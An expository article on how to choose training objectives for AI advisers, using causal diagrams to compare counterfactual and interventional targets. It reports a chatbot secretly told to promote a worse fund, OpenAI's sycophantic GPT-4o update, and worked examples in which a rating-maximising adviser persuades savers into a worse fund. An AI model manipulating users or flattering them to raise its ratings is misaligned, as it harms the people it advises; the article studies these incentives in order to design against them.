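# Counterfactual and interventional objectives for AI systems that advise people

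## How advice becomes a cause of the choice it concerns

An AI adviser is a system that sends a person a message, such as an answer, a recommendation or a ranked list, and leaves the choice to that person. Examples include chatbots that answer questions about money, recommender systems on shopping and video sites, and risk-scoring tools that some doctors consult. An adviser's developers have to pick a measure of success to train it on, which is complicated because the advice changes what people choose and sometimes what they want. People's later ratings may also be used to train the adviser further.

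### Two index funds and a chatbot

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment modelled on a person who is setting up a savings plan and asks an assistant which of two index funds to buy. Each investor first set an amount to invest in each of six periods, up to 100 units of an experimental currency that the researchers later converted into real pay. The investor then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same virtual index. Provider A took 2 units from every purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B took 6 units from every purchase and 3% of the final value. However the index moved, A was better for investors who put in less than about 67 units per period, and B was better for those who put in more. Each investor therefore had one right answer, regardless of their appetite for risk.

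Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better of two funds. Others first talked to a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and had a hidden instruction to promote one of the funds, picked at random. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 87.2% chose it. When it promoted the worse fund, 34.4% chose the better one. Ignorance does not explain the bad advice, because the same model named the better fund in 99% of trial queries when the researchers asked it neutrally.

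Investors also rated their satisfaction with the advice. The average was 4.08 out of 5 when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference is too large to be chance, but satisfaction was still fairly high in the second case, even though two thirds of those users ended up with a strictly worse product.

Most real advice can't be checked against a known correct answer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employed South Koreans to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then randomly showed each of them one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative. The two groups' final allocations differed by about 37% as much as the portfolios did. Four in five participants revised their plan, and most of those moved about halfway towards the recommendation.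 The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their return per unit of risk. Whether that was good for a given saver depends on how much risk the saver wants to take.

Talking to an AI system can also change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to an AI system daily for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share naming AI as a preferred partner for such conversations rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned non-personal topics, it barely changed, from 20.2% to 19.0%. None of these experiments ran the same month-long test on people's taste for financial risk, but the result makes it unsafe to judge advice against a user's preferences as if they were fixed.

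How people rate advice depends on what they already believe. *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar and Sun, 2025) reports a 2012 laboratory experiment in which participants watched videos of actors delivering scripted investment advice. Participants rated advice about 0.6 points lower on a nine-point scale when it contradicted their existing beliefs. The same videos still changed their beliefs and which funds they chose when real money was at stake. Advice that changes a person's beliefs therefore also changes how they will rate later advice.

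### Notation and a causal diagram

A few symbols keep the parts of this story apart.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the fund case |
|---|---|---|
| x | the situation when the person asks | the amount invested, the two fee schedules |
| m | the message | a recommendation of provider B, with reasons |
| ∅ | silence: no message, or one that nobody reads | the group without a chatbot |
| D(m) | the choice the person makes after message m | the provider picked |
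| θ(m) | the user state: beliefs and preferences after message m | views about fees, taste for risk |
| Y | the result | what the plan pays out |

The symbol θ comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), where it stands for anything in a person's mind, including emotions, that affects how they evaluate what the AI system does. The no-advice baseline is the situation in which the adviser stays silent. D(∅) is the person's unaided choice, and the preferences within θ(∅) are their uninfluenced preferences. Influence means any difference between how a person's beliefs, preferences or choices develop with the adviser and without it. The word does not imply blame, since it applies both to the investors whom the chatbot helped choose the better fund and to those it misled.

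Experimenters choose different baselines to represent the absence of advice. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 people and found that conversations with a Google model could change both beliefs and behaviour. Their comparison group read static information cards that favoured one side, so they measured the effect of a conversation relative to reading one-sided information. Greubel and colleagues instead compared a conversation with nothing at all.

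A causal diagram draws each variable as a point and puts an arrow from one to another when changing the first can directly change the second. For the fund case the main chain is

x → m → θ → D → Y

with further arrows from x to θ, D and Y, since the amount invested and the fees matter with or without a chatbot. The missing arrows are assumptions as well. There is none from m straight to Y, because a recommendation to one small saver does not move the index; it affects the payout only through the choice. Now add the user's rating as one more point, with arrows into it from both Y and θ. The message can then raise the rating by two routes, through a better result or through a changed user. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a similar picture for a recommender system, in which posts affect a user's opinion and both posts and opinion affect clicks.

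The diagram is based on a structural causal model, which gives each variable a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and a background term for everything the model leaves out. An intervention, written do(m), replaces the function that normally selects the message with the fixed message m and leaves the other functions unchanged. The value that a variable takes in this altered model is a potential outcome, so D(m) and D(∅) are potential outcomes for the same person. The model defines both, but we can observe only one.

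### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Judea Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

Association, P(d | m), measures how likely d is among cases where m occurred. In Pearl's example, a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. For a chatbot that recommends a risky fund to some users, the association is the share of those users who bought it. A high share is little evidence that the recommendation caused the purchases. If the chatbot recommends risky funds mainly to people who mention that they enjoy risk, the share would be high even if nobody read the recommendation.

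The interventional probability, P(d | do(m)), describes what happens when someone acts, such as when a shop doubles its price or a chatbot sends a particular message to everyone in situation x, whoever they are. Random assignment makes it possible to measure such effects, so the fall of 29.3 percentage points in the fund experiment, from 63.7% to 34.4%, can be attributed to the chatbot's promotion of the worse fund.

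Questions at the counterfactual level concern a case that has already happened. Pearl asks what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given what he earns now after two years of it. The matching question here is whether Ana, an investor who bought the worse fund after hearing the chatbot promote it, would have bought the better one if the chatbot had said nothing. In symbols, this is the probability that D(∅) is the better fund, given that D(m) was the worse.

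The experiment cannot settle whether the bad advice caused Ana's choice, but it puts the probability between 45% and 97%. After the bad advice, 65.6% of investors chose the worse fund. If the percentages are taken at face value, the advice must have turned at least 29.3% of all investors from the better fund to the worse, because that is the net fall in the share choosing the better fund. The figure could be as high as 63.7% if the advice turned everyone who would have chosen well and, oddly, pushed nearly everyone else towards the better fund. Dividing both figures by 65.6% gives the range for Ana. If the bad advice never drove anyone towards the better fund, the probability is 45%. That assumption is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because no investor made the choice under both conditions.

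The same problem arises with numerical outcomes. Van Amsterdam (2021), in *The difference between intervention and counterfactuals*, imagines a trial in which untreated patients score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and treated patients score 10, with a standard deviation of 2.5. One treated patient scores 15. A model with the correct averages but a single shared spread gives 6 as the score this patient would have had without treatment. A model with the correct spreads gives 1.2, but this assumes that a patient two standard deviations above average with treatment would also be two standard deviations above average without it. Van Amsterdam notes that choosing a treatment for the next patient does not require such an estimate, because that patient has no outcome yet and the interventional averages are enough.

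People who work on advisers often use "counterfactual" for questions on both the second and third levels, because both refer to a world without the advice. A designer who wants to predict what new users would choose without advice is asking a second-level question, and can study it by keeping the adviser silent for some users at random. The question moves to the third level when it is about a user who has already read the message and acted on it.

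### Rewards, ratings and the planning horizon

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps situations to actions. For an adviser, the actions are messages. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

The planning horizon is how far ahead this total reaches. Some designers count a fixed number of steps. Others multiply each reward by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) states that an agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. An invented example shows why the horizon matters for advice. Suppose an adviser is rewarded only by a saver's rating of each monthly conversation, whatever happens to the saver's finances. If the adviser gives plain, sensible recommendations,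 the saver rates each conversation 4 out of 5. The adviser could instead use the first month to persuade the saver to like frequent trading. That conversation earns a 2, but the saver then enjoys every later one and rates it 5. Over one month, sensible advice scores higher, 4 to 2. Over three months the two policies tie at 12, and over four, persuasion scores higher, 17 to 16. With an endless series of months and discounting, persuasion scores higher whenever γ is above two thirds.

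Language models learn from ratings slightly less directly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements of which answers are better and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". The method is now one part of a longer training process that also includes rewards for checkable tasks.

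It matters who rates the advice and when. An annotator who compares two answers to a stranger's question may find one persuasive, but does not act on it. A user who rates advice after it has affected them gives a post-advice rating, and companies have trained models on these ratings too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company believed that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. Small trials before release had given little warning because the users in them seemed to like the model.

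### What a log of past advice contains

Designers often train or test an adviser on logged data, which are records of conversations with an earlier version. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020), each row holds a situation, an action and the reward that followed. The rule that chose the actions is called the logging policy. Rows for language models can hold more. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) lists the user, the query, the action, the sentence shown to the user, the reward and, optionally, the probability with which the logging policy took the action. For example, a row from a fund adviser might show that a user invests 80 per period, that the adviser said "choose provider B" with probability 0.5, and that the user bought B and gave a rating of 4.

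The row doesn't show what this saver would have bought if the adviser had recommended A. The same kind of data is missing within a single conversation. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to predict how a user would reply to each of several drafts, but the user sees and answers only one, so a simulated user supplies the other replies. The effect of silence is especially hard to estimate, because an adviser that always answers leaves no rows with m = ∅. Most logs also hold clicks, purchases and ratings, from which θ has to be guessed.

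### With the advice or without it

An interventional target scores the adviser on what happens after its message has had its effect: the choice D(m), the result Y, or the rating from a user whose state is now θ(m). A counterfactual target instead uses the choice the person would have made without the message, D(∅), or the preferences in θ(∅). Both kinds come in several versions, and some designs mix them, for instance by judging the results of advice by the preferences a person would have had without it.

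In the fund experiment, 36.3% of the investors without advice chose the worse fund, so an adviser rewarded for matching unaided choices would recommend a strictly worse product to more than a third of its users. An adviser rewarded for satisfaction would gain only a third of a point by promoting the better fund, and it could also gain by changing what satisfies people. Payouts would have been a sound target here, but only because the researchers built a choice in which one fund beats the other for everybody, a ranking the pension savers did not have.

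## Four training targets for an adviser

Choosing a training target for an adviser involves two decisions. The first is whether to score the choice a person makes after the advice or the choice they would have made without it. The second is whether to evaluate that choice by the person's judgment after the advice, by the judgment they would have had without it, or by a measure independent of the person. The terms "counterfactual" and "interventional" don't separate these decisions, and in one well-known target, the choice made after the advice is scored by the judgment the person would have had without it.

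### The events and the judge

Carroll and colleagues write a reward as R_θ(s, a, s′), where an AI system takes action a in situation s, situation s′ follows, and θ is the state of mind from which a person judges this event. Two states of mind can give the same event different rewards, even if both belong to one person at different times, so the reward is undefined until somebody picks θ. Designers who assume a single fixed reward function make this choice without noticing. For example, if they reward a recommender system for each click, they set θ to the user's state of mind at the moment of clicking.

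According to *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), methods that infer goals from people's behaviour favour the preferences people showed early on, while reinforcement learning from human feedback favours the evaluations they give after the interaction.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a case in which only the judge varies. A child will adopt whichever career goal a parent names. In one version, the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father is certain to say "doctor". The child scores 10 under the banker's goal and 1 under the doctor's, because banking offers easier rewards. A child who wants a high score therefore asks the mother. Asking her teaches the child nothing, since both answers were certain beforehand, and only selects the standard the child will have to meet.

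### Formulas for the four targets

The targets can be written with two functions. Let u(d; θ) be the rating that a person in state θ gives to having chosen d, including the consequences of that choice. Let v(d) be the value of d on an independent outcome measure, one that the adviser cannot raise merely by changing the user's opinion. E[… | x] is the average over people in situation x.

1. The unaided-choice target: forecast P(D(∅) = d | x), the probability of each choice without advice.
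2. The uninfluenced-preference target: send the message m that maximises E[u(D(m); θ(∅)) | x].
3. The rating target: send the message m that maximises E[u(D(m); θ(m)) | x].
4. The outcome target: send the message m that maximises E[v(D(m)) | x].

The first two are counterfactual targets and the last two are interventional.

For the unaided-choice target, developers score the adviser's forecast against what people choose when the adviser is silent, so the formula contains no message. Developers may still show the forecast to users as a recommendation, but what users do after reading it doesn't affect the score. An adviser can therefore score perfectly without improving anyone's decisions.

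The uninfluenced-preference target evaluates a person's actual choice and its consequences by the preferences they would have had without the adviser's influence. Carroll and colleagues call a version of this the "natural shifts" reward. They distinguish it from an "initial" reward, which uses the preferences a person had at the start. The two would hardly differ over one conversation about index funds. They would differ over thirty years, because savers' preferences change as they have children and approach retirement, whether or not they use an adviser. The initial reward would still be based on the risk tolerance a saver had at 25.

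Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a stricter variant of this target. They divide the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" parts, such as a user's political beliefs, where a reward is hard to specify and deliberate harm is easy. They compute an action's utility as if the delicate parts had developed as they would under a default action, such as silence. This substitution applies wherever the delicate parts matter, so if they include the user's preferences, it changes both the user's predicted choice and the user's verdict on that choice, whereas the uninfluenced-preference target changes only the verdict.

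The rating target uses the same real choice and asks the person for a rating after the message has changed them. Carroll and colleagues compare the standard way of training language models on human feedback to a "final reward", which evaluates everything that came before according to the person's last state of mind. The comparison fits annotators less well than it fits users who have taken the advice.

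McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) give a formal model of the outcome target in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. A designer picks a rule that, for each case, recommends one of two options or sends no recommendation. The designer wants to maximise E[Y(D)], the average result of the decision that the human then makes. In their running example, a company's software advises a manager on whether to hire an applicant. Hiring costs c and a good hire brings in 1, so the company gains 1 − c from a good hire, loses c on a bad one and gets 0 if the manager rejects the applicant. The manager's opinion of the software is not part of the formula. McLaughlin and Spiess contrast this with the common practice of scoring recommendations as if people always followed them. That practice goes wrong when a manager ignores good recommendations or has information about the applicant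 that the software lacks.

For much everyday advice, nobody has a measure as clear as a company's profit on a hire. Kanwal and Tran would like to improve a person's "true experienced well-being", which combines objective flourishing with preference satisfaction, but they accept that no one can observe it directly. Preference satisfaction would also fail the test of independence, because an adviser could raise it by changing the person's preferences.

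### Three funds and three messages

An invented example shows how much the targets can differ. Savers choose among funds A, B and C. The adviser can stay silent, send an informative message that explains fees and risks, or send a persuasive message that makes C sound thrilling. The table lists the share of savers who choose each fund and how they rate it afterwards.

| | Silence | Informative message | Persuasive message |
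|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Share choosing B | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Share choosing C | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Rating of A | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Rating of B | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Rating of C | 2 | 2 | 12 |

On an independent measure, such as the retirement income each fund is expected to produce, A is worth 10, B 6 and C 1. For now, suppose that all savers in the same column share the same ratings but choose a little erratically. That is why 40% of them choose A without advice even though they rate B slightly higher.

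Each score is an average weighted by the choice shares. For the informative message, the three calculations are:

- uninfluenced preferences: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.2
- post-advice rating: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0
- independent outcome: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2

The same arithmetic for the other columns gives the full comparison.

| Target | Silence | Informative message | Persuasive message | Best action |
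|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfluenced preferences | 6.6 | 6.2 | 2.4 | stay silent |
| Post-advice rating | 6.6 | 8.0 | 11.1 | persuade |
| Independent outcome | 7.6 | 9.2 | 1.9 | inform |

The unaided-choice target has no row because it does not rank messages. The best forecast is 40% for A and 60% for B, so an adviser that had to name one fund would name B. If the developers displayed that forecast as a recommendation, they would be recommending the second-best fund to savers.

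Persuasion wins on ratings because persuaded savers are delighted with C. Their rating need not be as extreme as 12, since persuasion scores higher than information as long as they rate C above about 8.6. This would be true even if the independent value of C fell to zero.

Silence scores highest on uninfluenced preferences because this target ignores what savers learn from the informative message. The message moves a net 40% of savers from B to A, and savers who have not read it rate A one point below B, so the move lowers the score by 0.4 points. A designer might object that the savers' tastes never changed and they just hadn't known about B's fees. The symbol θ covers both beliefs and preferences, but Kanwal and Tran keep the two as separate variables, so a designer can hold tastes at their uninfluenced values while letting beliefs change. If the informative message works only by correcting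 beliefs, its score then rises from 6.2 to 8.0 and it beats silence. But the persuasive message might work through beliefs too. If it convinces savers that C will make them rich, its score rises to 11.1, so the designer also needs some check that the new beliefs are true.

If the messages affect choices only by changing θ, and the designer treats all of θ as delicate, Farquhar and colleagues' stricter formula predicts the unaided choice after every message. All three actions then score 6.6, so the adviser has no reason to prefer any of them.

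The change in the average rating splits into two parts, which makes it easier to see what the rating target adds. One part comes from the new choices, as the old judge sees them. The other comes from replacing the judge:

u(D(m); θ(m)) − u(D(∅); θ(∅)) = [u(D(m); θ(∅)) − u(D(∅); θ(∅))] + [u(D(m); θ(m)) − u(D(m); θ(∅))]

The informative message raises the average rating by 1.4 points, which is −0.4 from the choices plus 1.8 from the change of judge. Persuasion raises it by 4.5 points, which is −4.2 plus 8.7. Both increases come entirely from changing the savers, and the split alone doesn't show that the informative message leaves savers better off while persuasion leaves them much poorer. Showing that requires either the independent measure or an argument about which preferences deserve authority. A causal diagram can often settle the separate question of whether a target gives the adviser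 an incentive to change the judge.

### What "counterfactual" can mean

Targets called "counterfactual" can often be measured. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives a practical rule for sorting causal quantities into Pearl's levels. A quantity belongs to the second level, intervention, if it depends only on how each potential outcome, taken separately, is distributed across people. It belongs to the third level, counterfactual, if it depends on how the potential outcomes are related within the same person, or if it concerns one individual.

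By this rule the unaided-choice target, though counterfactual, is a second-level quantity, because a randomly chosen silent group is enough to measure it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares the choices of unaided and advised clinicians. In cases where the AI system wrongly advised against a high-quality treatment plan, 15.5% of unaided clinicians chose that plan, compared with 4.1% of advised ones. The 15.5% figure is an average unaided choice, which the researchers could observe without knowing what any particular advised clinician would have done without advice.

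Silence has to mean that the user receives no message from the adviser, though. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser always gave advice to one group. For the other, it withheld advice on a random subset of the decisions, and the researchers told participants that it advised selectively. Withholding advice made people who considered themselves financially expert more likely to accept the advice they did get, and tended to have the opposite effect on people who did not consider themselves expert. Users read meaning into the missing advice, and a saver who sees "no recommendation for this one" may take it as a warning or as permission to trust their own judgement, so the notice is itself a message. To measure D(∅), a designer should leave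 the adviser out entirely or prevent the user from reading its message.

Questions about particular advised people are harder to answer, as Ana's case showed. In the three-fund example, the same method of setting bounds shows that between a quarter and a half of the informed savers who choose A would have chosen it anyway. A larger experiment would not determine the exact share.

The question becomes answerable if it covers everyone who read the message, whatever they then bought. If the adviser informs a random half of the savers, 40% of that half would have chosen A without the message, just as 40% of the half who got no message did. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts such quantities on the third level, because they combine the treatment people received with the result of a different one. Wu and Wang put them on the second, because they do not depend on the joint distribution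 of two potential outcomes. They point out that the disagreement is about labels and does not affect what an experiment can measure.

The number of people the advice hurts depends on the joint distribution of two potential outcomes. Wu and Wang describe two groups of patients in which 40% survive without a treatment and 60% survive with it. The treatment saves 20% and kills nobody in one group, but saves 50% and kills 30% in the other. A randomised trial would give identical results in both. The informative message is ambiguous in the same way, since it may have moved anywhere from none to 20% of savers from A to B. Wu and Wang define the persuasion rate as the share of people who respond positively after a message, among those who would have responded negatively without it. This rate is exactly 90% for the persuasive message and fund C, because nobody buys C unaided, but it could be anything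 from two thirds to 100% for the informative message and fund A.

The uninfluenced-preference target can have the same problem, because it pairs a person's choice after the message with the preferences they would have had without it. The example avoided this by giving all savers the same ratings. Suppose instead that, without advice, 40% of savers would rate A at 9 and B at 4, while the other 60% would rate A at 4 and B at 9. The average ratings are still 6 and 7, and if everyone buys their favourite, the unaided choice shares are still 40% and 60%. Silence now scores 9. The informative message scores 7.0 if everyone who still buys B would have preferred it without advice, and 5.0 if they would all have preferred A. An experiment that measured only choice shares and average ratings could not distinguish these cases.

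A designer can get round the problem in two ways. The first is to average over the preferences found in the silent group without matching them to individuals. This gives 6.2 again but no longer judges each saver's choice by that saver's own preferences. The second is to ask savers for their ratings just before the message and use the answers as a stand-in for θ(∅), which is reasonable for a single short conversation. Farquhar and colleagues note that, for the effects in their formula, experiments suffice only over one time step, so a later questionnaire in a long relationship with an adviser would not work. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them, so even the first questionnaire may have some influence.

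Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Counterfactuals for the Future*, argue that counterfactual reasoning, usually used to imagine a different past, can also help predict what a known person or institution will do next. In their simplest model, a school's outcome is the sum of a factor that officials can change and an unmeasured trait that averages zero across schools. Suppose the factor is 1 and the outcome is 3, so the trait is 2. If officials raise the factor to 2 and the trait persists, next year's outcome should be 4, whereas the average for schools with a factor of 2 is only 2. Similarly, when a saver asks for advice every month, a designer can use what they bought after earlier messages to forecast their next unaided choice, provided that the saver's habits last and the designer's model of how messages affect choices is right. The second condition is hard to meet because two causal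 models can have the same diagram and agree about every intervention, yet give different answers about the same individual (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021).

Researchers who work with logged data use "counterfactual" in yet another sense. In *Recommendations as treatments*, Joachims, London and colleagues describe "counterfactual learning" as a search for the policy that would have performed best if it had been running when the log was made. They estimate each candidate's performance by giving more weight to logged messages that the candidate would have sent more often than the logging policy did, and less weight to the rest. They also call this approach an "interventional view" of recommendation. The term fits because the standard version of this task is to estimate how new patients would fare under a different treatment policy, as Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2022) point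 out in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*. Whether a particular past patient would have survived on a different drug is a separate problem that needs stronger assumptions.

Counterfactual learning in this sense works with any reward that appears in the log, including a post-advice rating. Suppose a company sends the three fund messages to savers at random and logs each message with the saver's rating. With enough data, the method would correctly estimate average ratings of 6.6, 8.0 and 11.1 and would select the policy of sending every saver the persuasive message. After receiving that message, 90% of savers buy C.

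## Reading an incentive to change the user from a causal diagram

In the three-fund example, working out which message each target favours required a full set of ratings and choice shares. Designers rarely have such numbers before they train an adviser, but they usually know roughly what affects what, because they write the training objective and decide what the user sees. This is often enough to tell whether a target could reward an adviser for changing its users.

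### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal diagram with three types of node. A decision node is a variable the AI system sets, a utility node is a quantity the system's training is meant to maximise, and every other node is a chance node. For an adviser, the message m is the decision and the score developers compute is the utility, U. An arrow into the decision marks information the adviser has when it picks a message, such as the situation x. The user's choice D is a chance node even though a person makes it, because the diagram describes only how the AI system is optimised. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same three node types to study how to get an AI system to report what it knows.

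The arrows do not show how strong the effects are, but a structural causal influence model does. It is a structural causal model in which the decision has no function until a designer or training process supplies a policy. An optimal policy maximizes expected total utility.

### When control of a variable matters

A system might benefit from a change it cannot cause. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) criticise an earlier definition of incentives for including such cases in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even though no move can make this happen. Carey and colleagues propose a narrower concept, which Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. It applies only to variables that affect the system's utility and that its decision can affect.

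The formal definition uses a nested potential response, which means putting one potential outcome inside another. Let m* be the message that an optimal policy sends in situation x, and let m′ be some other message. U(m*, X(m′)) is the utility if the adviser sends m* but the variable X takes the value it would have had after m′. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some situation x and some message m′ give

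E[U(m*, X(m′)) | x] ≠ E[U(m*, X(m*)) | x].

The right-hand side is simply the expected utility of the optimal policy.

In the three-fund example, an adviser that maximises ratings sends the persuasive message and gets an average rating of 11.1. If savers received this message but their state of mind, θ, developed as if they had heard nothing, the average would fall to 6.6, the same as after silence. This assumes that the message affects ratings only through θ. The 4.5-point difference means that the rating target creates an instrumental control incentive on θ. Statisticians call this difference a natural indirect effect, which is the part of the message's effect on the rating that runs through θ.

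The definition requires only that the two sides be unequal, so an incentive in this sense can exist even when the adviser lowers its own utility by affecting X.

### The path criterion

Calculating these averages requires the whole model, but Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows where such an incentive is possible. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model with this diagram has the incentive.

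The criterion is sound, so if the diagram is right, it identifies every incentive. If no path runs from the message to X, then X(m′) equals X(m*) and swapping one for the other has no effect. If no path runs from X to the utility U, the swap may change X but does not change U. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal.

The test is also complete, which means every path it finds could carry an incentive. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are 0. The message can be 0 or 1, and the utility equals the message. The only optimal policy sends 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had after message 0, every later variable on the path copies that 0, and the utility is 0. As a result, no other test based only on the diagram could safely rule out more incentives.

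### Posts, opinions and clicks

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a recommender system that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts are the decision and the clicks are the utility. The three chance nodes are the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's influenced opinions after seeing the posts. Arrows run from the original opinions to the model and from the model to the posts. The posts and the original opinions both affect the influenced opinions, and the posts and the influenced opinions both affect clicks.

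Applying the test means following the arrows forward from the posts. One arrow leads straight to clicks. Another leads to the influenced opinions, and from there to clicks, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The original opinions and the system's model of them affect the posts, but no arrows lead back to them. Changing them might well increase clicks, but the system can't change them through its choice of posts.

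The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The diagram would then have no arrow from the influenced opinions to the utility, but the posts would still affect predicted clicks, so the system would still have a reason to choose posts the user likes. The predictions must leave out any change of opinion caused by earlier posts, which the designers could achieve, for example, by training the model on users who have each seen only one post. Carey and colleagues add that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as its proxy, because an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions.

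### The four targets as diagrams

A diagram for comparing the four targets has separate nodes for the user's state after the message, θ(m), and their state without it, θ(∅). No arrow runs from the message to θ(∅), because θ(∅) is defined as the user's state when they receive no message.

With the unaided-choice target, the adviser's decision is a forecast, and its score depends on that forecast and on D(∅). The only path from the forecast to the score is direct, so the adviser has no incentive to change the user. This requires scoring the forecast against the choices of people who have not read it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows that if a question-answering system is rewarded for correct predictions that people read, a path runs from its answer through the state of the world to the reward. A respected system could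 predict that a company will go bankrupt and be proved right because the company's investors panicked. Similarly, a fund adviser scored against the choices of people who have read its forecasts can gain by persuading savers to choose the fund it predicted.

The uninfluenced-preference target has the path m → θ(m) → D(m) → score. The score also depends on the preferences in θ(∅), which the message cannot affect. The adviser therefore can't gain by changing the preferences used to judge the user's choice, but it can still gain by changing the state of mind that determines that choice. The stricter variant that Farquhar and colleagues propose also removes this opportunity.

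The rating target has the same path through the choice and a shorter one that bypasses it, m → θ(m) → score. The outcome target has only the path through the choice, provided that its measure is independent. If developers measured outcomes by asking users how satisfied they felt, the outcome target would also have a direct arrow from θ(m) to the score.

| Target | Can the adviser gain by changing the user's choice? | Can it gain by changing the judge? |
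|---|---|---|
| Unaided choice | no | no |
| Uninfluenced preferences | yes | no |
| Post-advice rating | yes | yes |
| Independent outcome | yes | no |

Three of the four targets admit an incentive to change the user's state of mind, including the one that uses uninfluenced preferences. That alone is no reason to reject them, since advice can improve a choice only by changing what someone believes or wants. An adviser that corrects a false belief about fees uses the same path as one that creates a false belief. The direct path from the user's state to the rating is more worrying, because the adviser can gain from it without improving anyone's choice, as with the persuasive message in the three-fund example.

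### Influence, incentive, intention and side effect

These four words have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. For example, an adviser can influence its users without having an incentive to do so, and the reverse is also possible.

Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing a person if the person's sequence of mental states has a different probability distribution under that policy than under an inaction policy, which always does nothing. They say an objective creates incentives for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This notion of incentive is broader than an instrumental control incentive.

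Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards a system only for behaving randomly. The optimal policy sends random messages, which may well change the people who read them. There is no instrumental control incentive, because no path runs from the readers' states of mind to the utility, but the objective still creates an incentive for influence by their definition. They chose this broader definition partly because they doubt that accidental influence is always less harmful than influence that the objective directly rewards.

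The three-fund example contains the reverse case. Under the uninfluenced-preference target, the adviser does best by staying silent, which influences nobody. There is still an instrumental control incentive on the savers' state of mind, because if savers who received no message had the state of mind that the persuasive message produces, most of them would buy C and the score would fall from 6.6 to 2.4.

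Intention concerns the reasons for a particular decision. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines it in a way that can apply to people and machines. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if that action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. A guarantee that the car would be destroyed would not change his decision, so its destruction is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

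Ward and colleagues prove that the same path criterion applies to intention and to instrumental control incentives. An agent cannot intend an outcome that lies on no path from its decision to its utility. If a path exists, the diagram alone is not enough to distinguish intention from an instrumental control incentive, even though an agent can have one without the other.

An adviser can have an incentive to change a user's mood without intending the change. In an invented example, developers score an adviser on a saver's returns plus the saver's mood. A blunt warning about fees adds 10 points for returns and subtracts 2 for mood, for a total of 8, while silence scores 0, so the adviser sends the warning. If the saver's mood stayed as it would have been after silence, the total would be 10, so there is an instrumental control incentive on mood. But the bad mood is an unintended side effect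 of the warning, because silence with a guaranteed bad mood would score −2, which is still worse than the warning's 8.

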